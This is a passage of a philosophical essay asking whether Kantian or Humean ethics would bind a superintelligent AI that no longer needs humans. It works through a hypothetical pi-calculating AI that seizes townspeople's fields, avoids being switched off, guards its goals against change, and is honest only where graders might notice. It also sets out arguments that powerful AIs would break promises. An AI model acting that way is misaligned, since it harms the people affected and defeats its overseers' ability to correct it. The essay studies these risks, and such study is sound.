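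Korsgaard has tried to supply the missing argument. *A Reconstruction of Korsgaard on Autonomy's Objective Value* explains her view that rational agents give value to the projects they take up. If I think my projects are worth pursuing because I have chosen them, I must value my capacity to choose, and you have the same capacity. It is harder to show that I must value your capacity too, since I could agree that your projects matter to you just as mine matter to me and still see no reason to do anything for yours. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Korsgaard replies that reasons, like the meanings of words, are public, so I can't treat yours as mere noise. But I can understand what you want and why without thinking that this gives me a reason to act, so I don't think the comparison with language shows that I must value your capacity to choose.

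If the formula is sound, people don't have to be useful or dangerous for others to owe them something. The weak creatures whom Hume left to our compassion were rational, so Kant would give them rights. But he says that beings without reason have only relative worth, as means, and he calls them things. This excludes horses, and Kantians need some further argument to include infants and people with severe dementia.

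### A nation of devils

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant claims that people can live under law without first becoming good. Even a nation of devils could set up a state, he argues, provided they could reason. Each devil wants laws for its own protection but secretly wants to be exempt from them. A good constitution would set their selfish aims against each other, so that in public they behaved as if they had no bad intentions. For example, one devil might refrain from robbing a neighbour for fear of the constable, and the constable might refuse bribes because a rival wanted his job.

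Kant concedes a great deal to writers like Hobbes here by accepting that self-interest can make someone a good citizen without making them a good person. But he describes the devils as beings who together need general laws to survive. Suppose there are ten of them, and each keeps the law because the other nine could starve it out. Then one finds a way to live without food and makes itself impossible to injure. The nine still have reason to keep the law among themselves, but the tenth no longer needs its protection or fears its penalties. The tenth may even support the law while exempting itself, if it finds it convenient for the others to stay orderly. The state could therefore survive even if one member takes whatever it likes.

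Kant knew that strong states behaved like this, and he condemned them for it. He remarks that a power that answers to no external law won't submit to other states' courts, and that a continent that feels superior to another will plunder or conquer it. The trading nations of Europe had treated America and other places as lands without owners because, he says, "they counted the inhabitants as nothing". He adds that these ventures brought in hardly any profit, but that isn't why he thinks they were unjust. He gives rights even to a lone traveller with nothing to trade. A country's inhabitants must not treat a peaceful stranger as an enemy, and they may turn him away only if this won't lead to his death.

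In a footnote, Kant says that all who can influence each other must live under some common civil law. He bases this on influence rather than need. If my neighbour accepts no law, he threatens me just by living nearby, so I may force him either to join me under one or to move away. Kant would therefore say that the tenth devil, which still lives among the others, has a duty to submit to law even though the nine can't make it. If Kant is right, it has a moral reason to submit because it can reason. But it won't act on that reason, because Kant's solution for devils was meant to work without anyone acting on moral reasons.

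### Can instrumental reason stand alone?

All this assumes that pure practical reason exists. Someone who agrees with Hume might accept Kant's account of skill and prudence but say that there is no other kind of practical reason. Fehige's *Instrumentalism* defines this position as the view that our choice of means can be more or less rational but our ends can't. Korsgaard argues that the position is unstable because even the rule that we should take the means to our ends rests on something more than desire.

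Kant saw no difficulty in that rule because he thought it true by definition that whoever wills an end also wills the necessary and available means, so far as reason governs what they do. Korsgaard thinks this was a mistake. A hypothetical imperative such as "If you want to be healthy, you ought to exercise" applies only to people who want to be healthy. But the general principle behind it, that we should take the means to our ends, holds for every rational being whatever their ends are, so she argues that the principle isn't itself hypothetical. Thomas Hill, whom she cites, disagrees because the principle doesn't require anyone to do anything in particular until we know their ends. Both accept that a fully rational person would follow it.

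If reason requires this of everyone, regardless of what they want, then at least one of its principles doesn't come from desire, and it would be hard to rule out other such principles in advance.

Korsgaard (2008), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, an essay first published in 1997, goes further and argues that nothing can require us to take the means to our ends unless there are also ends we are required to have. Part of her reasoning can be illustrated with a man who has decided to save a bad tooth. He needs to see a dentist today, but he is frightened and stays at home. If his end is simply whatever he wants most at the moment, he hasn't failed to pursue it, because he wanted to avoid the drill more than he wanted to keep the tooth. On this understanding of ends, nobody could ever break the rule that we must take the means to our ends, so the rule couldn't guide anyone. To say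 that he has gone wrong, we have to distinguish the end he has committed himself to from his strongest desire. He must regard saving the tooth as worth doing even while he would rather not.

This seems to me a good argument that we treat our ends as worth pursuing, but it gives less support to the claim that reason requires particular ends. The man may think his tooth is worth saving without supposing that reason commanded him to want it, and he could commit himself to a murder in the same way. Korsgaard needs another step to get to morality, which Wallace (2001) summarises. For her, to choose something is to accept a law about which features of one's circumstances give one reason to act, and accepting such a law commits one to Kant's moral law. Wallace calls the approach extremely ambitious. A poisoner could accept a law that an inheritance is a reason for him to kill, and it isn't obvious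 that he contradicts himself if he won't accept the same law for his nephew.

A Humean can also resist the first step of Korsgaard's argument. In *Against All Reason?*, Stephen Finlay argues that any rule about taking means must be one that people can reasonably be expected to follow and can also break, and that no version of the rule meets both conditions. If the man's end is what he wants most now, he can't break the rule. If his end is what he decided on last week, he can break the rule, but perhaps it is reasonable for him to drop that decision. If Finlay is right, Korsgaard has no requirement of instrumental reason from which to build an argument for a moral one, but the Humean can no longer say that the frightened man has broken a rule of reason.

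### A villain who makes no mistake

Even if reason has some rules that don't depend on desire, moral rules might not be among them. Foot's 1972 paper *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* compares morality with etiquette. If we advise a traveller to take a certain train and then learn that he is going somewhere else, we take back our advice. But a club secretary who tells a member not to bring ladies into the smoking room doesn't take it back on hearing that the member is resigning tomorrow and doesn't care what the club thinks of him. The rule applies whatever the member wants, yet nobody concludes from this that he has a reason to obey it.

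So a rule can apply to someone regardless of their desires without giving them a reason to follow it. Foot asks what morality has that etiquette lacks. People say morality is binding or inescapable, but she suspects this reflects how strictly we are taught it. Someone can feel that he has to be honest without there being any special sense in which he has to, just as he can feel as if he is falling when he isn't moving downwards. She thinks a man who rejects morality because he sees no reason to obey it can be convicted "of villainy but not of inconsistency". He need not be irrational either, since he may be getting exactly what he wants.

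Foot did not think this destroyed morality. She thought Kant was wrong to assume that people act for their own pleasure whenever they aren't acting from duty. Someone may want others not to suffer, or may love truth and liberty. Such a person has reasons to be charitable and just that don't depend on being paid or praised. People who don't care about these things may lack those reasons. Foot later gave up this view.

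Bernard Williams made a more general case in *Internal and External Reasons* (1979). He held that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead them to it from what already motivates them, including their desires, loyalties and projects. Deliberation can correct errors, so a man who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin has no reason to drink it, though he thinks he does. In a later essay, Williams discussed a man who treats his wife badly and sees nothing wrong with it. We can call him ungrateful, selfish or brutal, but on Williams's view he has no reason to treat her better if nothing he cares about could lead him to do so.

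Korsgaard answered Williams's 1979 paper in *Skepticism about Practical Reason* (1986). She accepts that a reason must be able to move anyone who is rational, but denies that it must therefore start from a desire that only some people have. If pure practical reason exists, being moved by it is part of being rational, and a person it doesn't move may be failing to reason well. Williams later agreed that his condition on reasons was compatible with Kant's view. If morality followed from deliberation as such, anyone could reason their way to it, whatever their starting point. But he didn't believe that anyone had shown how.

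### Why be an agent?

Korsgaard looks for that route in the nature of action. When I decide what to do, I have to regard the decision as mine rather than as already settled by outside causes. I must also decide on some principle, or my movements would just be things that happened to me. If the decision is to be mine, nothing outside my will can impose that principle. By the earlier argument about removing conditions, the only principle left is to act on maxims that could be laws for everyone. She concludes that following both the moral and the instrumental principle is part of what it is to act. Elsewhere she compares a bad action to a badly built house, which is still a house but fails as one because it lets in the rain.

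This would answer Foot's comparison of morality with etiquette, because a man who resigns from his club can stop caring about its rules but still has to decide what to do.

In *Agency, Shmagency* (2006), David Enoch imagines somebody who accepts that agents, by definition, aim to follow Korsgaard's principles, but replies that he is happy to be a *shmagent*. A shmagent does much the same things as an agent but doesn't have that aim. Enoch compares him to someone who moves chess pieces around a board with no interest in checkmate. Telling this person that he isn't really playing chess gives him a reason to try for checkmate only if he already has some reason to play chess.

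Luca Ferrero replied in 2009 that agency differs from chess because a person can ask whether to play chess without playing it, but anyone who asks whether he has reason to be an agent is already weighing reasons, and so is already acting as an agent. Enoch answered in 2011 that being unable to stop an activity doesn't give anyone a reason to do it well. Someone who had to play chess for life might still have no reason to try to win.

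I think Ferrero's reply defends the instrumental principle better than the moral one. A shmagent that never took any means to its ends would hardly do anything, so it is hard to imagine as an alternative to an agent. But it is easy to imagine a competent poisoner who makes plans, resists distractions and corrects his mistakes. Korsgaard can say that he acts defectively because he couldn't will his maxim as a law for everyone. He may admit this and ask why he should care. To answer him, she would have to show that he already relies on the moral principle when he chooses his means, such as the dose of poison.

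## Would Kant's argument bind or move an AI?

Suppose Korsgaard could show this, so that the poisoner was reasoning badly and morality followed from reason alone. The AI beside the town might still put its solar panels on the townspeople's fields. It might have no moral reason to leave the fields alone because, like a flood, it isn't the kind of thing that has reasons. It might have a reason but be unable to recognise it. Or it might know that it has a conclusive moral reason and take the land anyway. Kant was mainly concerned with whether the reason exists, but the townspeople would care more about whether it changed what the AI did.

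### Can a machine be under the moral law?

Kant thought the moral law held for every rational being, not only for humans. An AI that can reason would therefore have the same duties as anyone else, even if it did not need people. Under the formula of humanity, people count because they can choose their own ends, and they can do that whether or not anybody needs them.

All this assumes that the AI is a rational being in Kant's sense, which takes more than solving hard problems. Kant describes the will as the capacity to act according to the idea of a law. A woman does this when she keeps a promise because she thinks that people should keep their promises. A falling stone conforms to a law of physics but has no idea of it. A car's navigation system looks more like the stone, because it finds the quickest route to the hospital but can't ask whether the journey is worth making. On one Kantian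 view, any system that only computes the means to an end is a tool and not an agent, however well it computes. Kant mocked a similar case in the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788). If we were free only in the sense that our own thoughts drive us, he wrote, we would be no freer than a turnspit, which also turns by itself once somebody has wound it up.

The AI in the story is far more capable than a navigation system. It sets itself thousands of subordinate goals and drops the ones that don't work, but that may not be enough for Kant's argument to apply to it. In a footnote to *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793), Kant imagines the most rational being in the world, but one that always needs some inclination to make it act. This being could reason brilliantly about how to get the most of what it wanted and never suspect that there was a moral law. He adds that if we didn't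 find this law within ourselves, no amount of clever reasoning would produce it. The passage contradicts the view that ethics comes with greater intelligence, though people who hold that view sometimes cite Kant.

The philosopher Dieter Schönecker goes further, concluding in *Kant's Argument from Moral Feelings* (2022) that practical reason can't be artificial. On his reading of Kant, people recognise the moral law's authority through a feeling, chiefly respect for the law, rather than through proof. A being without moral feeling would therefore have no practical reason, and Schönecker argues that this rules out computers because they have no feelings. He has some support in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), where Kant says that a person with no moral feeling at all would be morally dead.

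But Kant also says, in the *Critique of Practical Reason*, that we can't attribute respect for the law to a supreme being, because nothing in such a being would resist the law. So practical reason doesn't seem to always require moral feeling. Schönecker could answer that the AI is different because its goal of calculating pi conflicts with sparing the fields, and perhaps a being with competing aims needs a feeling to counter the aim that conflicts with the law. His claim about computers is also open to dispute, since there is no agreed test for whether a machine feels anything.

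If Schönecker is right, the AI has no moral reason to spare the town. The townspeople would still lose their fields, but the AI would not have wronged them, any more than a flood would have.

### Intelligence without good goals

Suppose the AI does have a moral reason to cooperate. Whether it would recognise that reason and act on it depends partly on how its intelligence is related to its goals. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The name comes from a graph with intelligence on one axis and goals on the other, where every point represents a possible agent.

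The words "more or less" allow for exceptions. Bostrom notes that a very unintelligent system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and that a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. His claim is also only about which agents are possible. A superintelligence devoted to human welfare is as possible as one devoted to pi, though he thinks the second would probably be easier to build.

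Bostrom deliberately writes of intelligence instead of rationality or reason, because some philosophers count an agent as fully rational only if its ends are sensible, and he doesn't want to argue with them. He is concerned with instrumental rationality because that is what we need to know about to predict what a system will do. The orthogonality thesis is therefore compatible with Kant's moral theory. Kant may be right that an agent acts against reason when it evicts the townspeople, even if Bostrom is right that a highly intelligent agent could do so.

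If Hume was right that beliefs can't move anyone to act without some desire, an AI could learn every moral truth and remain unmoved. Bostrom thinks Hume's view supports his argument, but that his argument doesn't depend on it. Even if moral beliefs can motivate, an AI might have a desire strong enough to override them. It might also be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. Or its builders might make a system so unlike us that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire, but which still steers the world towards a goal.

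### Two meanings of "intelligence"

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon think that people who use the orthogonality thesis to argue that AI is dangerous have changed the subject. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021) reconstructs the usual argument from two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second, the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, meaning here a risk of human extinction.

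They accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The AI that escapes human control has *general intelligence*, the kind people have, but more of it. The AI that can have any goal has *instrumental intelligence*, the ability to find ways of reaching a goal someone has given it. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

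Müller and Cannon illustrate the difference with chess. An adult playing against a small child may decide that the point of the game is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win. She may also stop playing because something more important has come up. A chess program can't do either, since its model covers only the board. For the same reason, it isn't dangerous. To threaten anyone, its model would have to include facts beyond the board, such as that it can't win if somebody switches it off. But an AI that can reason about its electricity supply in this way might also be able to consider whether winning is worth the harm it does to other people.

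Müller and Cannon imagine a much-improved version of AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go. Those who fear such a system must suppose that it can think "I should kill all humans because that would improve my chances of winning" but can't think "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". They find this limit arbitrary. Humans reflect on their goals, sometimes revise them, and act on the revised ones, so Müller and Cannon expect a machine with more general intelligence than ours to be able to do the same.

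Dung's 2024 reply, *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, denies that anyone has to draw this line. Bostrom claims that intelligence is independent of final goals, not that it is independent of moral reasoning. A superintelligence might give better answers than any human to questions about what one ought to do, and write better papers on ethics, without caring about the answers.

In the town, the AI could know that eviction would make the townspeople miserable, and this would be useful to know because miserable people may resist. It could even ask whether it should go on wanting digits of pi, but its only standard for answering would be the number of digits. Suppose it would calculate 100 trillion digits if it kept its present goal and 60 trillion if it came to care equally about the townspeople. By its present standard, caring about them would be a mistake. So it could reconsider its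 goal, but it would have no instrumental reason to change it.

This also explains why the AI would act on some of its thoughts and not on others. It acts to avoid being switched off because that would mean fewer digits. It can understand as well as Müller and Cannon do that eviction is cruel, but that does not affect the number of digits.

Müller and Cannon anticipated a reply of this kind. They concede that an AI might have moral insight without moral motivation, but say that this extra assumption needs justification and would make the orthogonality thesis unnecessary. Dung doesn't consider it an extra assumption, because Bostrom's thesis was about motivation from the start. He seems right about an AI with a single fixed goal. But a very intelligent AI might not have such a goal, and Müller and Cannon can point out that the only generally intelligent beings we know of change their goals.

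Dung offers two explanations of why AIs might differ from us. The first is that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. This isn't very convincing, because people on hunger strike still feel hungry but have put something else above eating.

His second explanation is better, and it starts from how developers make these systems. In *reinforcement learning*, a system receives a numerical reward for some results and adjusts its behaviour to get more of it. Developers can train a system on almost any reward, provided it doesn't come too rarely. Some systems that play video games have learned to move in circles endlessly because this collected rewards. They became very good at maximising the score, but that didn't make the score more sensible to pursue. These systems can't reflect on anything, though, so they provide little evidence about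 systems that can. Dung leaves open whether developers could use just any reward to train a system that can handle a wide range of difficult real-world tasks.

If they couldn't, moral development might be harder to separate from intelligence than he supposes. The philosopher Peter Railton suggests, partly from evidence about psychopaths, that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethically relevant facts may depend on each other. If so, an AI that failed to notice people's suffering might be bad at many other things too. Dung replies that this is again a point about ability. It may give us reason to expect the AI to notice what it is doing to the town, but not to expect it to stop.

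### When moral knowledge is supposed to motivate

Philosophers who accept *motivational internalism* think this gap between knowing and caring can't exist. They hold that anyone who sincerely judges that they morally ought to do something is at least somewhat motivated to do it. In 2018 the mathematician Olle Häggström, whom Dung discusses, combined this view with *moral realism*, the view that there are objective moral truths. If such truths exist and can be known, a superintelligence would know them, and if knowing them motivates, it would want to act on them.

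Both views have many supporters. In a 2020 survey of philosophers that Dung cites, about 65% of specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, accepted or leaned towards realism. About 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism, and about 45% rejected it or leaned towards rejecting it. If the two views were independent, roughly 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true figure is probably lower.

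Many internalists hold only that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and the AI may be neither. Many also think that other motives can defeat moral motivation. Suppose the AI's judgement that eviction is wrong motivates it with a strength of 1, and the prospect of extra digits with a strength of 3. It would take the fields, though it might slightly prefer fields with nobody on them.

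Dung's main objection would apply even if moral judgements always motivated everyone. He imagines an *amoralist*, someone who understands the theory of morality very well but doesn't care about morality at all, such as a professor who writes excellent papers on the wrongness of theft and steals from her colleagues. Strong internalists don't dispute that such people could exist, but they think the professor doesn't sincerely judge theft to be wrong. They say she either uses the word "wrong" without fully meaning it or lacks the concept.

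Internalists could say that an AI that called killing wrong while it turned everyone into paperclips wasn't making a real moral judgement. Dung reads internalism as a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, not about which machines people could build. A realist might answer that an AI that can't make real moral judgements is missing some truths, and so isn't really superintelligent. That may be a fair use of the word, but the AI could take the fields knowing only about land, energy and the town's defences.

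### What if rational beings converge?

In *The Singularity* (2010), Chalmers considered what Hume's and Kant's views of values each imply for AI. If Hume was right, values are independent of intelligence, so an AI's builders might be able to give it values like ours, but its intelligence wouldn't correct any mistakes they made. If Kant was right, builders would have less control over a superintelligence's values, but the more rational it was, the better those values would be.

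An AI with better values would not necessarily be better for humans, even if a Kantian might find such values reassuring. The essay *What might superintelligences value?* (Oxford University Press, 2015) argues that an AI can look after people reliably only if it understands from the inside what it is like to have goals, pleasures and disappointments. That would make it a rational agent, and if Kant was right, its values would converge with those of other rational agents. But as it learned more about the universe, it might discover some cosmic purpose in which humans have no part, and reluctantly set people aside even though its builders had made it friendly. Trying to make an AI friendly could therefore leave us worse off than building a machine that never reflected on its values.

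Kant would not accept that reason could lead an AI to disregard humans, because he thought reason required respect for every rational being, including us. Someone who hopes that AIs will converge on good values therefore has to show both that they will converge and that reason leads to something like the formula of humanity. Korsgaard's difficulties with the poisoner are a sign of how hard the second is to show.

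### Petersen and the unfinished goal

In *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016), the philosopher Steve Petersen argues that an AI might have to reason its way to its final goal, and that this reasoning could turn out to be ethical.

He begins by pointing out that most goals are vague. If an AI's goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, do staples count? Do paperclips count if they are 20 nanometres long, or so flimsy that they would snap at once? Do they count if nobody is left to use them? Nobody could write out all the answers in advance, so the AI would have to learn them.

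It is puzzling how an agent could learn a final goal. If it changes its goal for a reason, that reason seems to come from a deeper goal, which was then the real final goal, and if it has no reason, it hasn't learned anything. Petersen answers that we often fill in vague aims without having a more exact aim behind them. A woman who wants to do something useful with her retirement has to decide what would count as useful, not just find the best means to it. She decides by *coherence*, or how well her aims and beliefs fit together, which Petersen thinks has enough content to guide her without being another goal.

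Coherence alone doesn't make an agent good. Petersen mentions the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants to maximise suffering. So Petersen adds some beliefs that he thinks any superintelligence would have, and he begins with Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. In the philosopher Sharon Street's more detailed version, a woman called Hortense books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little money on anaesthetic. She knows that when Tuesday comes she will care about the pain and cancel, so she has to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. She seems less like one person with an odd preference than like two people in conflict. Petersen concludes that a coherent agent has to cooperate with its future selves.

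For software, it may be unclear who those future selves are. An AI can copy itself, merge with other programs or build a successor, and there may be no fact about which of the results is the same AI. Petersen thinks it would identify with whatever carries on its goals. By the same reasoning, it would see its human designers as earlier links in the chain of goals. If they built it to make paperclips because they wanted to clip paper, it should make useful ones. If the designer was a mad scientist, the AI would see that her goals grew out of other people's. It would eventually look for the most coherent way to combine everybody's goals, which Petersen thinks is plausibly what ethical reasoning is.

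Even if the AI treats its copies as itself, it has no such tie to the townspeople. Knowing where a goal came from also doesn't oblige anyone to adopt the intentions behind it. A farmer's son may know that his parents had children so that someone would take over the farm, and still want to be a dentist. An AI that wanted to do what its designers meant would study their intentions, but in that case its builders have already given it a helpful goal.

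Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%, and admits that an AI with a goal simple enough to specify in advance might be as dangerous as Bostrom fears. The town's neighbour may be such an AI, since its goal is to calculate pi, which mathematicians have defined exactly. Its builders would still have left some questions open, such as whether a digit counts twice if the AI calculates it twice, and how long the AI has to keep the result. But the AI could answer these questions coherently without considering the town.

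### The Kantian shift

An AI might also come to value people through dealing with them. Humans sometimes begin cooperating for their own benefit and end up caring about their partners. LessWrong's entry on benevolence calls this change a *Kantian shift* and credits Kant with describing it.

In *The Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant says that someone who often does good to others will eventually come to love them. If the same were true of AIs, the years in which the AI needed the town's technicians might leave it fond of them. Kant's argument for morality doesn't depend on such fondness, since he thinks we have reason to help people whatever we feel about them.

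The entry argues that this is unlikely to happen to a powerful AI, because an agent that changes its goals usually becomes less likely to achieve the ones it had. Most people would refuse a pill that made them enjoy cruelty, even if it would also make them very happy, because they judge the pill by the values they have now. The pi-calculator would likewise judge a growing fondness for the townspeople by its current goal, and on the earlier figures that fondness would lose it 40 trillion digits. Bostrom calls the protection of one's final goals *goal-content integrity*, and thinks that almost any agent has an instrumental reason for it. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examined the idea using decision theory in *Instrumental Divergence*, and found that even if an agent's desires are chosen at random, instrumental rationality biases it towards preserving them.

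A bias is weaker than a rule, and protecting a goal takes effort. Suppose the AI could keep itself from growing fond of the town by using computing that could otherwise produce a trillion digits. If the chance of growing fond was 2%, its expected loss would be 0.8 trillion digits, so it wouldn't act. If the chance was 5%, the expected loss would be 2 trillion digits, so it would use the computing to protect its goal.

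Agents also sometimes have reasons to change their final goals. One reason, which Miller and colleagues discussed, is to win others' trust. Bostrom mentions an agent that wants to become compassionate. People who decide to have a child may expect to love it for its own sake, even if they don't much like children now. But these agents already want something that the change would bring them, whereas the pi-calculator wants only digits of pi.

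Lincoln Cannon, who reported Fox's talk and is not Müller's co-author, objects that humans and even existing computer programs have competing goals and adjust their behaviour to the context. He doubts that an intelligence too inflexible to do this would count as superintelligent. However, an agent can adjust its behaviour without changing its final goals. A chess program may give up its queen in one position and protect it in another while trying to win in both. Cannon's objection is stronger against the idea that an AI must start with one settled goal. An AI with several conflicting aims might have no fixed standard for rejecting a new one, and concern for people could become one of its aims before it had sorted out the rest.

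The objection from goal preservation also assumes that the AI can see the change coming and prevent it. People rarely plan to grow fond of their colleagues, and they often notice only afterwards. While an AI is still in training, it may not know what its goals are, and its developers can change them without its consent. Concern for people is therefore more likely to take hold early, while the AI still depends on them, than after it has become powerful enough to protect its goals. If it did take hold, the AI would have the same reason to protect its concern for the townspeople as the pi-calculator has to protect its interest in pi.

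That protection might be incomplete. Bostrom points out that an agent may discard part of its goals if storing or processing that part takes a lot of resources and the agent rarely faces a choice in which it matters. An AI that cared about the town but had moved most of its work to other planets might rarely face such a choice.

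## Can concern for people outlast the need for them?

An AI that cared about the townspeople would have a reason to spare their fields whether or not it needed them. *Care* is the weight an agent gives to another's welfare for its own sake, and it supplies a reason on almost any theory of what reasons are. Even Hume and Foot, who doubted that someone who cares about nobody has a reason to be kind, did not doubt that someone who cares has one. A caring AI would have this reason without settling whether Kant was right or expecting anything back.

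Care can't replace promises or rights. A caring AI would hold back a flood it had never promised to stop, but it might also move everyone to a safer valley against their will because it judged they would be happier there. People who want an AI to accept their refusals therefore need it to care about their choices as well as their comfort.

Whether an AI would come to care about people, and whether it would still care once it stopped needing them, are questions of fact. Most of the evidence on them is about humans.

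### Why people keep promises that no longer pay

A man who borrowed money from a friend may repay the friend's daughter after the friend has died, even if nobody else knew about the loan. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, a page that accompanies their book on superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares ask why any species would evolve feelings that lead to this. They explain that a good reputation is valuable but its benefits come late, and natural selection has trouble producing genes that make people keep only the deals that affect their reputation. An instinctive distaste for lying and cheating was easier to evolve. That distaste persists when nobody is watching, so people sometimes keep promises at a loss, and a few choose to die rather than act dishonourably.

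A crude instinct against cheating can beat calculation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a man has 100 chances to cheat, each worth 1 to him. Twenty are perfectly safe. In each of the other 80, he would certainly be caught and lose 30. If he judges each chance correctly 95% of the time, he takes 19 of the safe ones and 4 of the unsafe ones, so he gains 23 and loses 120. He ends up 97 behind a man who never considers cheating. But if he judged correctly 99.9% of the time, he would gain about 20, lose about 2.4, and do better than the honest man.

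Honour therefore suits creatures that are bad at telling when cheating is safe. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a sufficiently capable AI could get all the benefits of honour without having the feeling. It would keep its word only when doing so served its goals.

They also point out that human honour often fails when one side is much stronger. Europeans broke some of their treaties with Native American tribes once the tribes could no longer resist, and many people who rose to power betrayed the backers they no longer needed. We would expect roughly this if honour evolved among people who could usually retaliate. So human concern can outlast its benefit in a single deal, but the human case gives less reason to expect that concern would survive a lasting change in who holds power.

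### Could training produce something similar?

Developers train language models on an enormous amount of human writing, full of promises, friendships and arguments about how to treat the weak. They then reward answers that people approve of. They can also reward a model for being kind to someone who could never repay it, which evolution did little to favour. An AI might therefore acquire something like honour or care even though it had no ancestors who needed a good reputation.

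Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that *gradient descent*, the procedure that adjusts a model bit by bit to improve its score, would arrive at the same shortcut that evolution did. Even if training did produce some preference about promises, they think it would lead the AI away from real promise-keeping, much as a taste for sugar and fat led humans to ice cream. Humans evolved that taste because it helped them survive, but ice cream does nothing to help them pass on their genes. An AI that liked kept promises might satisfy its preference by running millions of simple programs that make promises to each other and keep them.

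Much depends on which dispositions training rewards differently. Suppose an AI handles 1,000 practice cases in which it could overcharge a confused customer, and graders reward it for honesty. An AI that is always honest would get the same score as one that is honest only when graders might notice. Training would then not favour the extra condition, and the AI might learn the simpler disposition to always be honest. But if the graders miss cheating in 30 cases and the AI scores higher by cheating in those, training favours an AI that can recognise when cheating will go unnoticed. Better grading makes real honesty more likely but can't guarantee it.

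Training might also instil care for something that only resembles people's welfare, such as their approval. Mohseni extends his bargaining model to cover this. Suppose an AI gives others a weight, α, of 0.9, but only half of what it tracks responds to how well people are doing. It then bargains like an AI with an α of about 0.82 that tracks their welfare directly. If only a tenth responds, it bargains like one with an α of about 0.47.

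Yudkowsky and Soares concede that weaker AIs may keep deals, especially after training to talk like honourable humans, but they expect such AIs to stop doing so once they become superintelligent. They suggest thinking of the mature AI as a different person, and note that most adults don't feel bound by promises they made at four. But many adults still love the people they loved at that age, so the comparison casts less doubt on whether an AI's care would last than on whether its promises would. An AI that did care about people would also have a reason to preserve that care as it became more capable, as it would any other final goal.

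An AI that cares about people might still change its mind. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, discuss arguments that our values lose their justification once we learn where they came from. In their example, a woman believes baobab trees are native to Australia, then discovers that someone gave her a pill designed to make her believe it. The belief could still be true, but she no longer has grounds for it. If natural selection gave us our values because they helped our ancestors reproduce, perhaps we have no grounds for those either. An AI could reason the same way about the concern its developers trained into it. Dale and Saad point out that it might change its values in response to such an argument even if the argument was unsound.

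The same argument applies to selfish values. Dale and Saad cite Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who argue that evolution undermines egoism but not universal benevolence. An AI that accepted this would keep caring about people, but perhaps no more than about any other being that can suffer. François Jaquet argues that evolution also discredits our preference for our own species. Some concern may also be unaffected by these arguments. Parents who learn that their love for their children evolved don't usually love them less, because their love never depended on a belief about its origin.

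### Giving to people who can't refuse

Economists use the *dictator game* to measure how people treat someone with no power over them. One player decides how to split a sum of money, and the other has to take whatever they are given. In the *ultimatum game*, the second player can reject the split, leaving both with nothing, so even a selfish first player has a reason to offer a decent share.

Robert Forsythe and colleagues compared the two games in 1994, using sums of $5 and $10. Proposers in the ultimatum game offered nearly half on average, while dictators gave roughly a quarter, so fear of rejection explained a large part of the proposers' generosity, but not all of it. In 2011, the economist Christoph Engel combined the results of many dictator games. *Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025) reports his finding that people gave away about 28% on average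 and tended to give a smaller share when there was more money to divide. More than a third of Engel's dictators gave nothing, about one in six split the money equally, and about one in twenty gave it all away.

Even these gifts don't come purely from concern for the recipient. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) notes that a dictator may give out of altruism, to follow a norm of fairness, or to keep a good opinion of himself. He may also want the experimenter to think well of him. In another experiment from 1994, Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues arranged the game so that not even they could tell who had given what, and about two thirds of the dictators kept everything.

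Being identifiable also affects how people behave in groups. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) reports an experiment with a video game called Clean Up, in which players can spend time on work that benefits the whole group. Players contributed more when they could identify each other than when they were anonymous, and their groups earned more. The difference was very unlikely to be due to chance.

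Some people give anonymously to powerless strangers, so human concern doesn't depend entirely on being seen. But this concern is usually modest, and many people show none. An AI that faithfully copied how people behave would inherit this pattern, but one that took its values from what people say about kindness might behave better than they do.

In a dictator game the players are simply given the money, which makes it unlike most dealings between the strong and the weak. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) describes an experiment by James Cox, Elinor Ostrom and James Walker that used a shared resource instead. They put 280 people into groups of four. In the version that resembles a fishery or a forest, each group owned a fund of $120. Taking $3 from the fund paid the taker $1 and reduced every member's share of what was left by 75 cents, so the taker gained 25 cents and the other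 three together lost $2.25. In some groups one member, the "king", moved last and could take everything that remained. Adding this role alone pushed groups towards exhausting the fund.

### What happened to horses, citizens and the sick

Historical cases show what happens over longer periods when the strong stop needing the weak. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around the First World War, but only about 3 million by 1960. Many farmers were fond of their animals, but those who bought tractors still had less reason to breed more foals. Numbers later recovered in part because people enjoyed riding, so horses that still gave people something they wanted did better than those that had only pulled ploughs.

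Biology has an example that involves no affection. Almost every complex cell contains mitochondria, which descend from bacteria that once lived on their own. Mohseni mentions a single-celled organism, *Monocercomonoides*, that lost its mitochondrion after it acquired another way to do the mitochondrion's essential work.

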